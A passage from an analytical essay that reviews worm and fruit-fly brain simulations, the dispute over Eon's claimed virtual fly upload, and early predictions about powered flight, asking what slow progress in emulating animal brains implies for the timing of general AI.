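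They then built a simulation from the connectome, taking the strength of each connection from the anatomy and estimating its sign from gene activity. They stimulated the same neurons in the simulation. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But the predictions were so poor overall that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

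The team next let a computer choose the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. Agreement improved but remained poor. This is probably the study's most informative result, because it suggests that better estimates of sign and strength alone would not make the map's predictions accurate.

Part of the discrepancy came from signals outside the synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release peptides in the usual way, and the mutants' responses fitted the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it in ordinary worms produced strong responses in neurons that the simulation predicted would stay inactive. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through signals outside the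 synapses, and considered that a minimum.

The study has some weaknesses. The worms could not move during the recordings, and even when free, the engineered strain crawls at about a fifth of the normal speed or less. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But the evidence from RID and the finding that many directly connected pairs showed no response don't depend on the simulation.

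Randi and colleagues also used the recorded responses to simulate which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm, and their predictions were more accurate than those from the connectome. They took the timing, sign and strength of each signal directly from their data instead of guessing them. However, they chose the six neurons that drove the simulated activity by looking for a good fit, so the comparison somewhat favors their model.

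### Attempts to build the whole worm

OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. By early 2011 he and the neuroscience student Stephen Larson had assembled a team. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues describe the project in *OpenWorm* (2014) as a set of interchangeable modules that other scientists could modify as new data arrived. One simulates the neurons, and another simulates a soft body moving through fluid.

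Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity, so OpenWorm had to infer many of the missing measurements from related channels in other animals. Signals travelled from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm could not sense its own movement. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* credits the project with basic locomotion but not with following a smell or learning.

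Crawling is weak evidence that the model's neurons are accurate, since many combinations of neuron properties can produce it. Researchers have even used a worm's network to drive a simulated fly's body. OpenWorm's developers now have a stricter test. Their *Master Reference List* includes the recordings by Randi's team as the main data for one tier of validation.

In December 2024, a team led by Lei Ma published BAAIWorm, a simulation that connects a worm's brain and body in a feedback loop. The simulated worm senses the concentration of food around it, its neurons process the signal and contract 96 muscles, and the resulting movement changes what it senses next. The worm zigzags towards the food. Removing synapses from the model disrupts the activity of the whole network and impairs forward movement, a prediction biologists could compare with damaged worms.

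Much of BAAIWorm's nervous system is fitted. The team checked its model neurons against electrode recordings for five representative cells, and gave the others values according to their functional group. An optimisation program then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the mean squared error in the correlations between neurons was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the team tuned the network to reproduce recorded activity, this figure is better evidence that the model fits decently than that it can predict anything new.

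Accounts of BAAIWorm's size also disagree. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* claims that it models all 302 neurons, while the 2025 report and ccli both give 136. The announcement concedes that the senses are simplified. ccli objects that the model only zigzags forward and does not learn. She considers the lack of learning its worst omission, since even worms with identical genes behave differently.

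A larger network does not necessarily produce a larger repertoire. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* presents modWorm, a model that uses the complete connectome and includes feedback from the body's posture. The simulated worm moves forwards or backwards when it is pushed or when particular neurons are stimulated. That is impressive for a model with so much biology in it, but it covers only a small part of the list that Haspel's group drew up.

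### Learning the worm from recordings

Other researchers train models on recordings of neural activity instead of trying to specify every cell. In a 2025 report, Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The best networks' predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. These models have no body and receive no sensory input. The researchers estimate, based on how quickly extra data reduced the error, that predictions of around two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

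Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modelled only the neurons that switch the worm between going forwards, reversing and turning. In the journal version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, they stimulated the simulated neurons one by one and compared the results with the measurements from Randi's team. With no stimulus, the simulated network settled with its forward neurons more active than its reversal neurons. The model therefore predicts that a worm left alone is biased towards moving forwards, as earlier work had found.

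*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) trained a model on neural activity and body shape, then used it to predict a worm's movement from a neural recording kept out of the training data. This was a real test because nobody could have tuned the model to the answer. But each experiment captured only some of the worm's neurons, so the paper simplified the problem by treating each neuron's activity as independent of the others once the behaviour is known. The model can therefore translate between neural activity and movement without explaining how one neuron drives another, which is the hard part of a structural match.

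Haspel and colleagues propose to measure directly how every neuron's output depends on all of its inputs, including peptides. Each worm would carry a light-activated switch in randomly chosen neurons, usually one to three. An automated system would move worms under a microscope, flash a light and record the response of the whole nervous system. The researchers would use machine learning to infer these relationships from the combined data. One such system could process about 50,000 worms a year.

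They prefer stimulating neurons to just watching them because two neurons can be active together without either influencing the other. In a test on a simulated network of 100 neurons, extra recording time reduced the errors somewhat, but stimulation reduced them greatly. They estimate that the real project would need the equivalent of about 250 days of continuous recording, but admit that this is very uncertain because nobody knows how complicated the neurons are.

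### Missing data, little money or a hard problem

Missing data is the best-supported explanation for the slow progress. Haspel's group thinks it has always been the factor limiting OpenWorm, and this fits the finding that a simulation built from measured responses performs better than one built from wiring. According to an article in Asterisk, the tools for recording a whole worm brain either did not exist or were not ready when the earlier projects stalled. Its author is building a worm simulation himself, so he has a stake in the problem now being solvable.

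Earlier optimistic forecasts also proved wrong. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project to study living worms with light, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. ccli jokes that every five years, people expect a full simulation within the next decade. The new forecasts at least include numbers. If someone collects several thousand recordings with plenty of stimulation and the models barely improve, missing data will no longer be a good explanation for their shortcomings.

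Lack of money is part of the explanation, but it is hard to say how large a part. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains of any species. It found no focused research organisation devoted to the worm and no published funding plan for the proposal from Haspel's group. The Human Brain Project won about 1 billion euros from the European Union but did not simulate a human brain, which shows that money is not sufficient. However, that project had vague goals and a far harder target, so it is weak evidence of what a well-run worm project could do.

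The problem may also be hard in itself, because the worm is more complex than its neuron count suggests. A single neuron can handle separate signals in different parts of the cell, and the receiving side of a worm synapse has about half as many proteins as a mammal's. Individual worms also differ in their wiring, so a model averaged over thousands of them might not describe any one worm correctly. ccli suspects that simulation projects have gone wrong by treating nervous systems as circuits at all.

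### What each explanation would imply for AI

If missing data is the main obstacle to simulating the worm, the failure to simulate it is almost no evidence of how far away AGI is. The attempts of the 2010s would have failed whether AGI was ten years away or two hundred. AI developers have every weight of their networks in a file, so they don't need a microscope to find the connections. They can also record the activity of every unit, repeat an input exactly or change one connection at a time.

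A shortage of money would be equally uninformative, since AI research doesn't suffer from it.

Difficulty is the explanation that could worry an AI developer, but its cause matters. If the worm is hard to simulate because evolution built it from complicated cells that leak peptides onto one another, an engineer can avoid the problem by building with something else. But if scientists measured everything and still couldn't explain how so few neurons produce flexible behaviour, that would suggest they are missing a principle that AI systems might be missing too. Haspel's group hopes to find design principles in the worm that would make AI use less energy and resist attacks better, but these would be improvements to AI rather than prerequisites for it.

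Computer chips show that copying a system and building one can be very different tasks. ccli recalls a 2017 paper in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor, and concluded that the answer was no. Engineers had already been designing and manufacturing microprocessors for decades, so it would have been badly wrong to take the neuroscientists' failure as a sign that computers were a distant prospect.

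Defenders of the worm argument can fairly reply that engineers had a design for the microprocessor, whereas nobody has an agreed design for general intelligence. The comparison shows that reverse engineering can lag far behind construction, but not that AGI is close. Reverse engineering could also advance without any progress in AI. A well-funded laboratory might complete the measurements that Haspel's group describes and produce a convincing simulation of the worm within a few years. The worm would then stop being an argument against AGI, even if no AI system had become more capable.

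## The fruit fly: whole-brain models and the virtual fly dispute

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very simple simulation built from its wiring has made surprisingly good predictions. In March 2026 a company claimed to have uploaded a fly. Neuroscientists objected, and the debate helped clarify what copying a nervous system would involve.

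The models are built from a connectome that Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. It contains 139,255 neurons from one adult female and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, then fly laboratories, dedicated teams and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The software found about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, but the wiring diagram includes fewer than half of them.

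A map of one fly's brain is a reasonable but limited guide to other flies' brains. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2023) compares the map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses usually appeared in both, although their strengths varied considerably. One fly had almost twice as many neurons as the other of the most common type in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning and memory. The map is therefore probably more reliable for inborn reflexes than for anything an individual fly has learned.

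The map also stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. About a thousand "descending" neurons carry signals there from the brain. Like the worm's map, the fly map leaves out most of what determines how each neuron behaves.

### A whole brain with one adjustable number

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) filled those gaps with the simplest defensible assumptions. It simulated 127,400 neurons from an earlier release of the map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that most of the neurons missing from that release were light receptors.

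Every simulated neuron follows the same rules, which modellers call "leaky integrate-and-fire":

1. The neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts (mV).
2. When another neuron fires, it gives this one a push 1.8 milliseconds later. The push equals 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between them, upwards if the sender excites and downwards if it inhibits.
3. Pushes from different neurons add up, but each fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level.
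4. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

If *v* is the voltage, *g* the total push and *t* the time in milliseconds, the equations are d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52))/20 and d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/5. If a neuron fires once through 100 excitatory synapses, the push is 27.5 mV, but it fades so fast that the receiving neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, peaking about nine milliseconds later. The receiving neuron needs a rise of 7 mV, so it does not fire. If the sender fires a second time ten milliseconds after the first, the two effects overlap and the receiver fires. The sender would need about 160 synapses to make the receiver fire with a single push.

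The team took most of the values from earlier measurements and models of flies, and the signs from software that predicts each neuron's chemical messenger. They adjusted only the 0.275 mV, so that a moderate sugar signal would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 helps a hungry fly extend its proboscis, or mouthpart, when it tastes sugar.

The model therefore had some help with the basic response to sugar, but the wiring also mattered. MN9 fired in every simulation that used the real connection strengths. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

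For the largest test, the researchers bred flies in which red light switches on a chosen type of neuron. They tested 106 types from the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 would activate MN9, and 10 of those made living flies lift the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would not activate MN9, but 4 of them produced a movement. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, but guessing "no movement" every time would have got 92 right, so the 10 correct positives are much more impressive than the overall score.

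Some of the model's predictions were new to biologists. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, but not enough to stop it from firing when the sugar signal was strong. Bitter-sensing neurons could stop it completely. The team then activated each class in living flies. Both classes made the flies less likely to reach for weak sugar water, but only the bitter neurons prevented the response when the solution was 20 times stronger.

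The model also did well on the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae, even though nobody had used that circuit to tune it. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron in this circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Although both groups have this direct connection, the model predicted that only the first would strongly activate the neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons blocked the second group's signal, but the team has not tested that explanation in flies.

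Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91 per cent were consistent with their experiments. Excluding the 106 predictions from the red-light test, where most of the answers were "no", the figure was 84 per cent.

Some of the errors have likely explanations. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. This is why the model missed a neuron called Phantom, which may promote feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed to predict that flies need a neuron called Usnea to feed normally. When the team disrupted Usnea's ability to process peptides, the flies behaved as if the neuron had been silenced, so Usnea may act through chemical signals that the map doesn't show.

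These results look much better than those of the worm simulation Randi's team built from a connectome, but the tests were very different. Randi's team measured how thousands of pairs of neurons affect each other. Shiu's team mostly asked whether a strong stimulus would reach a known output, and they don't trust their model's exact firing rates. They also expect it to do badly wherever signals outside the synapses matter, and they cite the worm as evidence.

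### Training the unknown numbers

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) handled the missing information differently. They kept the wiring of the visual system's motion-detecting part fixed and trained the model's other parameters. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike, which left 734 unknown numbers: each type's resting voltage and reaction speed, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types.

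The team trained the network to work out how things were moving in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. A small second network read out the answer. It received the simulated fly neurons' activity from only one instant, so it couldn't detect motion by itself and the simulated neurons had to detect it.

After training 50 versions, the team compared them with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or dimming light, and the typical response across the 50 versions was correct for all 32. The simulated networks also correctly predicted which neurons detect the direction of motion. Accurate predictions required both the detailed wiring and training on the task. Networks with the detailed wiring but random values for the unknown numbers predicted the preference for brightening or dimming light quite well,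 but not which neurons detect direction. Networks trained with only a rough version of the wiring did badly.

Even with both, the 50 versions differed in how some neurons behaved. In living flies, a type called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the networks, but in others it responded to downward motion or to neither. The networks with the correct response did slightly better on the task, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for those where T4c responded to downward motion. So a network can have the fly's wiring and do the fly's task well, yet still work differently inside. Measurements from living flies can rule out the wrong versions. Choosing the networks with the correct T4c response also selected for the correct behaviour in two of the neuron types that feed into it.

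### A fly that walks without a fly's brain

Neither of these models has a body. Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built a detailed fly body in a physics simulator and used reinforcement learning to make it walk and fly realistically. The networks that control it don't include a fly connectome. Researchers often train simulated animals by imitation. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes this as a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a program learns to copy an expert, which can be a real animal whose movements researchers have recorded.

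For walking and flying, this approaches a behavioural match without a structural one. It covers only a small part of what a fly does, since real flies also navigate over distances, interact with other flies and form long-term memories. Flying in a simulator is also easier than building a robot fly. Still, the researchers reproduced two of the animal's most difficult physical skills without a copy of its brain. People who cite the fly as an obstacle to AI need to explain why similar training could not produce its other abilities.

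### Eon's virtual fly

In early March 2026, Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes him as calling it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

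The company's technical account was much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published on 10 March, describes a combination of existing models. The brain is mainly the one that Shiu, who now works at Eon, had published in 2024. The body is NeuroMechFly, an academic model with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

1. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, software activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model.
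2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads from those neurons.
3. Software reads a handful of output neurons. Two of them control steering, another controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers in the body turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model didn't have to coordinate six legs. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which you can learn a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. But copying those controls doesn't reproduce the rest of the car. The Eon team also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron would affect the body.

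Eon also acknowledged other limits. The team had connected Lappalainen's visual model to the brain, but called its contribution somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did. Hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. Eon wrote that nobody should yet take the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behavior. That position is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that the company had uploaded a fly.

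The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on whole-brain emulation, objected that the body was doing the walking while the brain model acted as a switch. It argued that even random signals could look like fly behaviour, because the controllers would turn them into tidy steps. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The glowing neural activity in the video came from the visual model, which barely influenced the fly.

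The foundation is right about the walking, but its comparison with random signals goes a bit too far. Random signals might produce convincing steps, but they wouldn't reliably make the fly groom when it was dusty or eat when it tasted sugar. Shiu's model can produce those responses, and his shuffling test suggests that the real wiring matters, at least for feeding. But a programmer could get the same responses with a few written rules, just as a simple wheeled robot can follow a smell, so the video can't show that a copied brain was necessary.

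Srinivas Turaga, who worked on both the Lappalainen and Vaxenburg models, made a similar criticism in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He thought any random network joined to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Because Eon had not published the details, he could not tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

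### A worm's network in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill, fly researchers at the University of Washington, had talked to Eon about a collaboration that never happened. In December 2025 their team began building a deliberately absurd virtual animal, and they released the result about two weeks after Eon's announcement. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes the animal, which combines a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons with the fly body that Vaxenburg's team had built.

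The body has 148 sensors that report the positions and movements of its parts. The researchers sent these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. Activity then spread through the worm's wiring, which they left unchanged. A separate artificial network read the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to the 42 actuators that drive the fly's legs. They trained only this network, using reinforcement learning to imitate the joint movements of real walking flies.

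The result walked very realistically. But a worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its entire body, so the model is not a copy of either animal. Brunton and colleagues call it scientifically meaningless. All the learning took place in the added network, and they argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's just as well.

Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence of a copied brain, as crawling was for the worm simulations. The sphinx shows that a model can walk convincingly without a copied brain if researchers train something between the brain and the legs to produce that movement. An observer who sees only the walking can't tell how much of it comes from the connectome.

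The experiment differs from Eon's work in two ways. Eon says its team connected the brain model by hand to controllers that could already walk, rather than training a new network on the brain model's output. The sphinx also only walks, whereas Eon's brain model had to start grooming and feeding in response to different sensations. The sphinx therefore gives strong reason not to treat realistic steps as evidence, but weaker reason to doubt that Shiu's model contains useful information about flies.

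The journal eLife published the preprint *The digital sphinx* with three reviews on 17 August 2026. Its editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid, but the reviewers wanted more evidence. One pointed out that Brunton's team had not tried a random network. If a random or shuffled network drove the legs less well, the worm's wiring would be contributing something after all. This is a serious omission, especially as the team could easily run the experiment with its existing model.

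Two reviewers also questioned whether the model is meaningless. Worms crawl in rhythmic waves and flies walk rhythmically, so training might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to legs. Brunton and colleagues instead attribute the rhythm in the worm neurons to regular feedback from the moving legs. Testing a random network would help settle this too. Another reservation was that rhythmic movement may be unusually easy to obtain this way, and that making a worm's connectome steer a fly by sight might be much harder.

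Brunton's team knew that their model was wrong because they had built it to be wrong. The third reviewer raised the most difficult question, which was whether they could have discovered from the model's results that it was a bad copy if they had used a fly's connectome and sensible connections to the senses. Good performance probably would not have been enough to reassure them, since some of Lappalainen's networks did the task well with T4c responding in the wrong direction.

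### What would count as copying a fly

Computing power is probably not a barrier to simulating a fly. On the same crude assumption as for the worm, simulating its 130 million synapses takes between 13 billion and 1,300 trillion operations per second. An ordinary graphics card can manage the lower figure, and a few of the cards used in AI data centres could manage the higher one. Training has brought simulated walking and flying close to a behavioural match, but nobody has yet combined these with the rest of a fly's behaviour in one simulated animal, or achieved a structural match.

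A new map of a male fly, released since the eLife reviews, covers the nerve cord as well as the brain and includes over 166,000 neurons, according to *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* in Tom's Hardware. Programmers quickly connected it to video games such as *Doom*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (14 September 2026) and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the projects whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly, which seemed to play a rhythm game, admitted that it was overtrained on one song and could not play others.

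The new map should make it possible to replace some of the trained controllers with the circuits that flies actually use to move their legs. To show that the result was a structural match, researchers would need tests that a well-trained impostor would be likely to fail:

- **Scrambled wiring.** They could replace the connectome with a random or shuffled one and repeat all the training. If the virtual fly behaves just as well, its behaviour is no evidence for the copied wiring.
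- **Unseen recordings.** The simulated neurons should fire in the same patterns as their counterparts in living flies, in recordings that nobody used to build the model. Carboncopies wants this test to cover periods when the fly isn't performing a task, too.
- **Interventions.** Silencing or activating a neuron should have the same effect in the simulation as in a living fly. Shiu and colleagues did this for two circuits, which is why their paper is better evidence than Eon's video.
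- **Changing states.** A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same drop of sugar, and a good copy should reproduce the difference without a programmer adding a rule for it.

A model that passed all of these would be a convincing copy of a typical fruit fly. Uploading a particular fly is a stricter standard, because the copy should also have that fly's memories. Biologists could, for example, teach a fly to avoid a certain smell, map its brain and see whether the simulation avoided the smell too. Even a perfect wiring map may not show everything the fly has learned.

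## The first aircraft and the example of birds

Before powered flight, some educated people looked at birds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible or millions of years away. They used birds as a benchmark, much as others now use the worm and the fly to judge AI. Since people did go on to build aircraft, we can check which steps in that reasoning failed.

### Le Conte's fifty-pound limit

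In 1888 Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, argued in the magazine *Popular Science Monthly* that nobody would ever build a true flying machine. A Utah newspaper reprinted his conclusion as Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*. It has three steps:

1. No animal much heavier than 50 pounds (23 kg) can fly. Nature has reached that limit and, despite its utmost effort, has not passed it.
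2. An animal is far more effective than any machine people can hope to make, so a successful flying machine cannot weigh more than 50 pounds either.
3. A flying machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.

Le Conte added that a bird's "engineer", its brain, weighs perhaps an ounce, while a human engineer weighs 150 pounds. The pilot alone would be three times too heavy.

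The first step relies on a law of scaling. If a bird doubles in every dimension, its weight becomes eight times as large, but its wing area becomes only four times as large. The strength of its muscles and bones also grows only fourfold, because it depends on their cross-section. Each square metre of wing must then support twice the weight. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the bigger bird must fly about 1.4 times as fast. The power it needs is roughly proportional to its weight times its speed, so it needs about 11 times as much. Its muscles weigh only eight times as much, and large wings also beat more slowly, so at some size the muscles can't supply enough power.

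Wilbur and Orville Wright ran into this law as children. Wright and Wright (1908), in *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, recall building larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter powered by rubber bands, and finding that the bigger ones flew worse. They had not known that a machine twice as long needs eight times the power. (Their eight allows for the extra weight but not for the extra speed.)

Le Conte's argument failed at its second step. His first step is about right for living birds, since the heaviest flying bustards weigh around 20 kg, but wrong for extinct animals. The pterosaur *Quetzalcoatlus*, discovered in the 1970s, probably weighed 200 kg or more. His third step was correct, and the Wrights' first powered machine weighed about twice his minimum.

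Even if a bird is better than any machine of the same weight, machines need not have the same maximum weight as birds. A bird's limit depends on its muscles, its flapping and the proportions of a body that has to grow, and a builder can change all of these. A mute swan weighs about 10 kg and has about 0.65 square metres of wing. A swan scaled up to the weight of the Wrights' machine would have about 7 square metres, whereas the machine had 47. The machine could therefore fly much more slowly than the giant swan and needed much less power for its weight. The Wrights could build such large wings because they stacked one above the other and braced them with struts and wires, which no bird can grow.

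Le Conte also assumed that nature had been trying to produce heavier flying animals. Natural selection favours a heavier bird only if the extra weight helps it survive and breed, and for most birds it would not.

Heavy machines had begun to cast doubt on Le Conte's weight limit well before 1903. In a 1901 lecture, reposted by HackerNoon as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright cited an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s. This was Hiram Maxim's steam-powered aeroplane, which weighed 160 times as much as Le Conte allowed. It crashed almost at once because its operators could not balance or steer it. It was therefore not a successful flying machine, but its failure was unrelated to Le Conte's argument.

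### The New York Times and the ten million years

On 7 October 1903 an aircraft designed by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, slid off its launching track and fell into the Potomac River. Two days later The New York Times ran an anonymous editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer noted that a bird that flies well is the product of many generations, and thought scientists were wrong to expect the same result from a single act of genius with worse materials.

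The famous forecast, near the end, is that mathematicians and mechanics working together might produce a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years", provided they could first overcome the weight of their materials relative to their strength. The estimate is based on the assumption that evolution needs a thousand years to make a flyer out of a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand for a bird with no wings.

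The editorial is clearly meant to be funny, so it is a little unfair to treat its figures as a calculation, but it does make an argument. The writer multiplied the time that evolution needed by a thousand, because a bird "tries to fly" and so helps its own development, whereas a machine is passive. This is wrong, since a bird's efforts don't give its descendants better wings, and the multiplier has no other support. The starting figures are also far too low, because flight in birds took millions of years to evolve. With a realistic figure, the same method would have predicted a wait of billions of years.

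The Wrights flew 69 days later. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) calculates how far off the forecast was. The number in the title is based on the lower end of the forecast's range, and the upper end was ten times as far off.

The editorial contains a better argument that people seldom quote. Its writer was willing to believe that Langley's equations were right and that his machine ought to fly as well as a hawk, but argued that no workshop could build it exactly as designed and that even small errors would be fatal in a flying machine. This was a reasonable worry about a machine that had to balance itself. The Wrights avoided much of the problem by letting the pilot correct errors in the air.

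Writers can easily exaggerate how many people shared the editorial's view. The Wright brothers remembered that by 1900, after several failures and deaths, the public put believers in flight in the same class as inventors of perpetual motion. But Scientific American's *Myths about the Wright Brothers* rejects the story that everyone believed flying was impossible. Both can be true, since the public may have given up while engineers such as Octave Chanute, who had published a history of attempts at flight and tested his own gliders, still took the problem seriously.

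### What the Wrights took from birds

Birds gave the Wright brothers a reason to start. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899* quotes their reasoning that people might reasonably expect to fly, since other creatures do so at pleasure. They decided to begin by learning what had gone wrong for earlier experimenters, and in May 1899 Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for information. Much of what they learned in the first years came from other people's books. According to a reprinted history, *The Wright Brothers*, they relied partly on the writings of the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, and Langley's work strengthened their belief that the problem could be solved.

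The Wright brothers probably took one important idea more directly from birds. Wilbur wrote to Chanute in May 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. He planned to apply the same twist to a biplane glider and had already tried it on a kite, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

Builders had tried other ways to keep an aircraft balanced. Some put the weight far below the wings, but the machine then swung like a pendulum. Others raised the wingtips to form a shallow V, which helped in calm air but made the balance worse in gusts. Lilienthal and Chanute had the pilot shift his body from side to side. The Wright brothers thought this could never work for large machines, because a pilot's weight and range of movement are limited, while the force of a gust grows with the area of the wings and the speed of the wind.

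Twisting the wings doesn't have this limit. The pilot makes one wing meet the wind at a steeper angle and the other at a shallower one. The steeper wing lifts more, and the machine rolls. The correcting force comes from the same wind as the disturbing force, so both grow with the size of the wings and the strength of the wind. The brothers deliberately built a machine that would not right itself, and left the balancing to the pilot.

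The twist did not work properly at first. In free flight the wing at the steeper angle also met more resistance, slowed down and dropped, so the machine turned the opposite way from what the brothers expected. A fixed vertical vane at the back made this worse. They eventually solved the problem with a movable vertical rudder that worked together with the twist. Birds have no vertical rudder, so the brothers could not have copied this solution from them.

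The Wright brothers based the shape of their wings on measurements. Their 1901 glider had wings curved like Lilienthal's, with an area of 308 square feet, but it lifted far less than they had calculated from published tables. They suspected that the tables were wrong and built testing apparatus in Dayton, including a small wind tunnel. They used it to measure nearly 50 wing shapes at 19 angles each.

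The Wright brothers found that a square plate caught more pressure at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45. Every earlier experimenter had found the opposite, and the brothers nearly doubted their instruments. To check the result, they fixed two plates to a weathervane, 80 degrees apart. If their tables were right, the vane could not stay pointing straight into the wind. The slightest turn would put one plate at 39 degrees and the other at 41, the plate at 39 would catch more pressure, and the vane would swing further until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. When they tested the vane, it swung as the tables predicted. In the autumn of 1902 a new glider based on the tables made nearly 1,000 flights, some against a wind of 36 miles an hour.

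The design of the Wright brothers' propellers did not come from birds. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, whereas the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and an engine with two propellers for thrust. They expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found only rules of thumb. So they treated a propeller as a wing that travels in a spiral, and after months of argument they could design one by calculation. Their propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed.

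Orville later said he could think of nothing original that he and his brother had learned from birds. He compared learning from them to learning magic from a magician. Once you know the trick, he said, you notice things you missed before. This doesn't fit very well with Wilbur's letter, which is better evidence of what Wilbur was thinking in 1900 because he wrote it at the time. But the letter doesn't establish whether he saw the twist in buzzards first or recognised it there after thinking of it himself. Orville's comment is surely fair about the wind-tunnel work and the propeller.

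### The machine of 1903

The Wrights designed their first powered machine to weigh 600 pounds, including a pilot and an eight-horsepower engine. The engine turned out more powerful than expected, so they added 150 pounds of reinforcement. *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* contains second-hand figures that the French experimenter Ferdinand Ferber got from Chanute's letters: a span of 12.9 metres, 47.3 square metres of wing, 12 horsepower and a weight of 338.61 kg. That weight is about 747 pounds, close to the 750 implied by the brothers' own account.

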